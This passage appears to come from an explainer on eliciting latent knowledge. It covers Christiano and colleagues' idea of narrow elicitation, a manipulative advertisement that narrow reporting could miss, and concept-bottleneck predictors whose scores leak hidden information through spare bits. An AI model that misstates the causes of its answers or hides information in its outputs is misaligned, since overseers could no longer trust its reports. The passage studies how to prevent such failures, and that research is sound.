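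Christiano and colleagues restrict the questions in another way, which they call *narrow elicitation*. They want correct answers only to questions that already mean something to people, in cases where the answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what had happened. These cases include a quick swap of the diamond for a fake but not the replacement of its atoms one at a time over many years, so they wouldn't count a wrong answer about the gradual replacement as a failure.

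A thought experiment about a man called Bob, whose brain somebody has filled with tiny machines, illustrates the limits. When Bob is asked for a random number between 1 and 10, the machines make him say 7. People expect no explanation beyond chance here, so "it was random" is an acceptable answer. When he is asked for the capital of France, the machines make him say "Paris". It would be plainly wrong to report that he answered from what he learned in school. The reporter doesn't have to explain the machines, but it mustn't claim that the normal cause produced the answer.

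They argue that this could be enough because people mainly need AI systems to keep them safe while they work out what they want. If things are going well, nobody should doubt that people are alive and healthy, so any doubt would itself be a warning.

However, some of the worst outcomes could come about through events that count as chance. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who shows someone a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, the viewer decides to devote his life to making paperclips, and no step along the way looks wrong to him. A narrow reporter can't distinguish such a plan from noise. They suggest comparing many futures that would have looked equally good to him beforehand. In nearly all of them, he sees some other advertisement and thinks a life of making paperclips would be bad, so the real future stands out. But the AI would have to answer questions about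 advertisements that nobody showed, and they aren't sure it could.

People could also extend their own concepts, as scientists have always done. Doctors once blamed epidemics on miasma, or bad air, and a reporter limited to that vocabulary would have trouble describing a virus. AI assistants could explain new discoveries to the owner, so that she learns the concepts she lacks and can then ask about them. This would work best for natural patterns that people have missed.

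The problem is that training a network to explain why a particular protein folds as it does may take much more computation than training one only to predict how proteins fold. Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, because otherwise developers will be tempted to do without it. Science also can't find a boundary that depends on people's interests. For example, a complete account of the guard's nervous system would not settle whether he had really consented to the risk.

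Finally, developers could try to build predictors that use human concepts from the start. *Research Agenda*, a proposal for synthesising standalone world-models, aims to develop a process that outputs a symbolic model of the world. Its author optimistically estimates that this would take three to five years, but says that one of the main challenges is a problem Wentworth and Lorell are working on. If their programme fails because the world has no suitable abstractions, this proposal may well fail too.

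A cruder method that needs no such theory is to force a network to make its forecasts through a fixed list of human concepts, with people labelling each one during training. If the list leaves out something that matters, the forecasts get worse, and a competitor without the restriction will have the better predictor. The concept scores may also carry information unrelated to the concepts. If the network stores its score for "diamond present" as a 16-bit number, the yes-or-no answer needs only one bit, which leaves up to 15 for other information, or up to 15,000 across a list of 1,000 concepts. Researchers have found leaks of this kind in real networks. Rounding every score to yes or no would remove the spare bits, but training could still give "diamond present" a different meaning in scenes that nobody can label.
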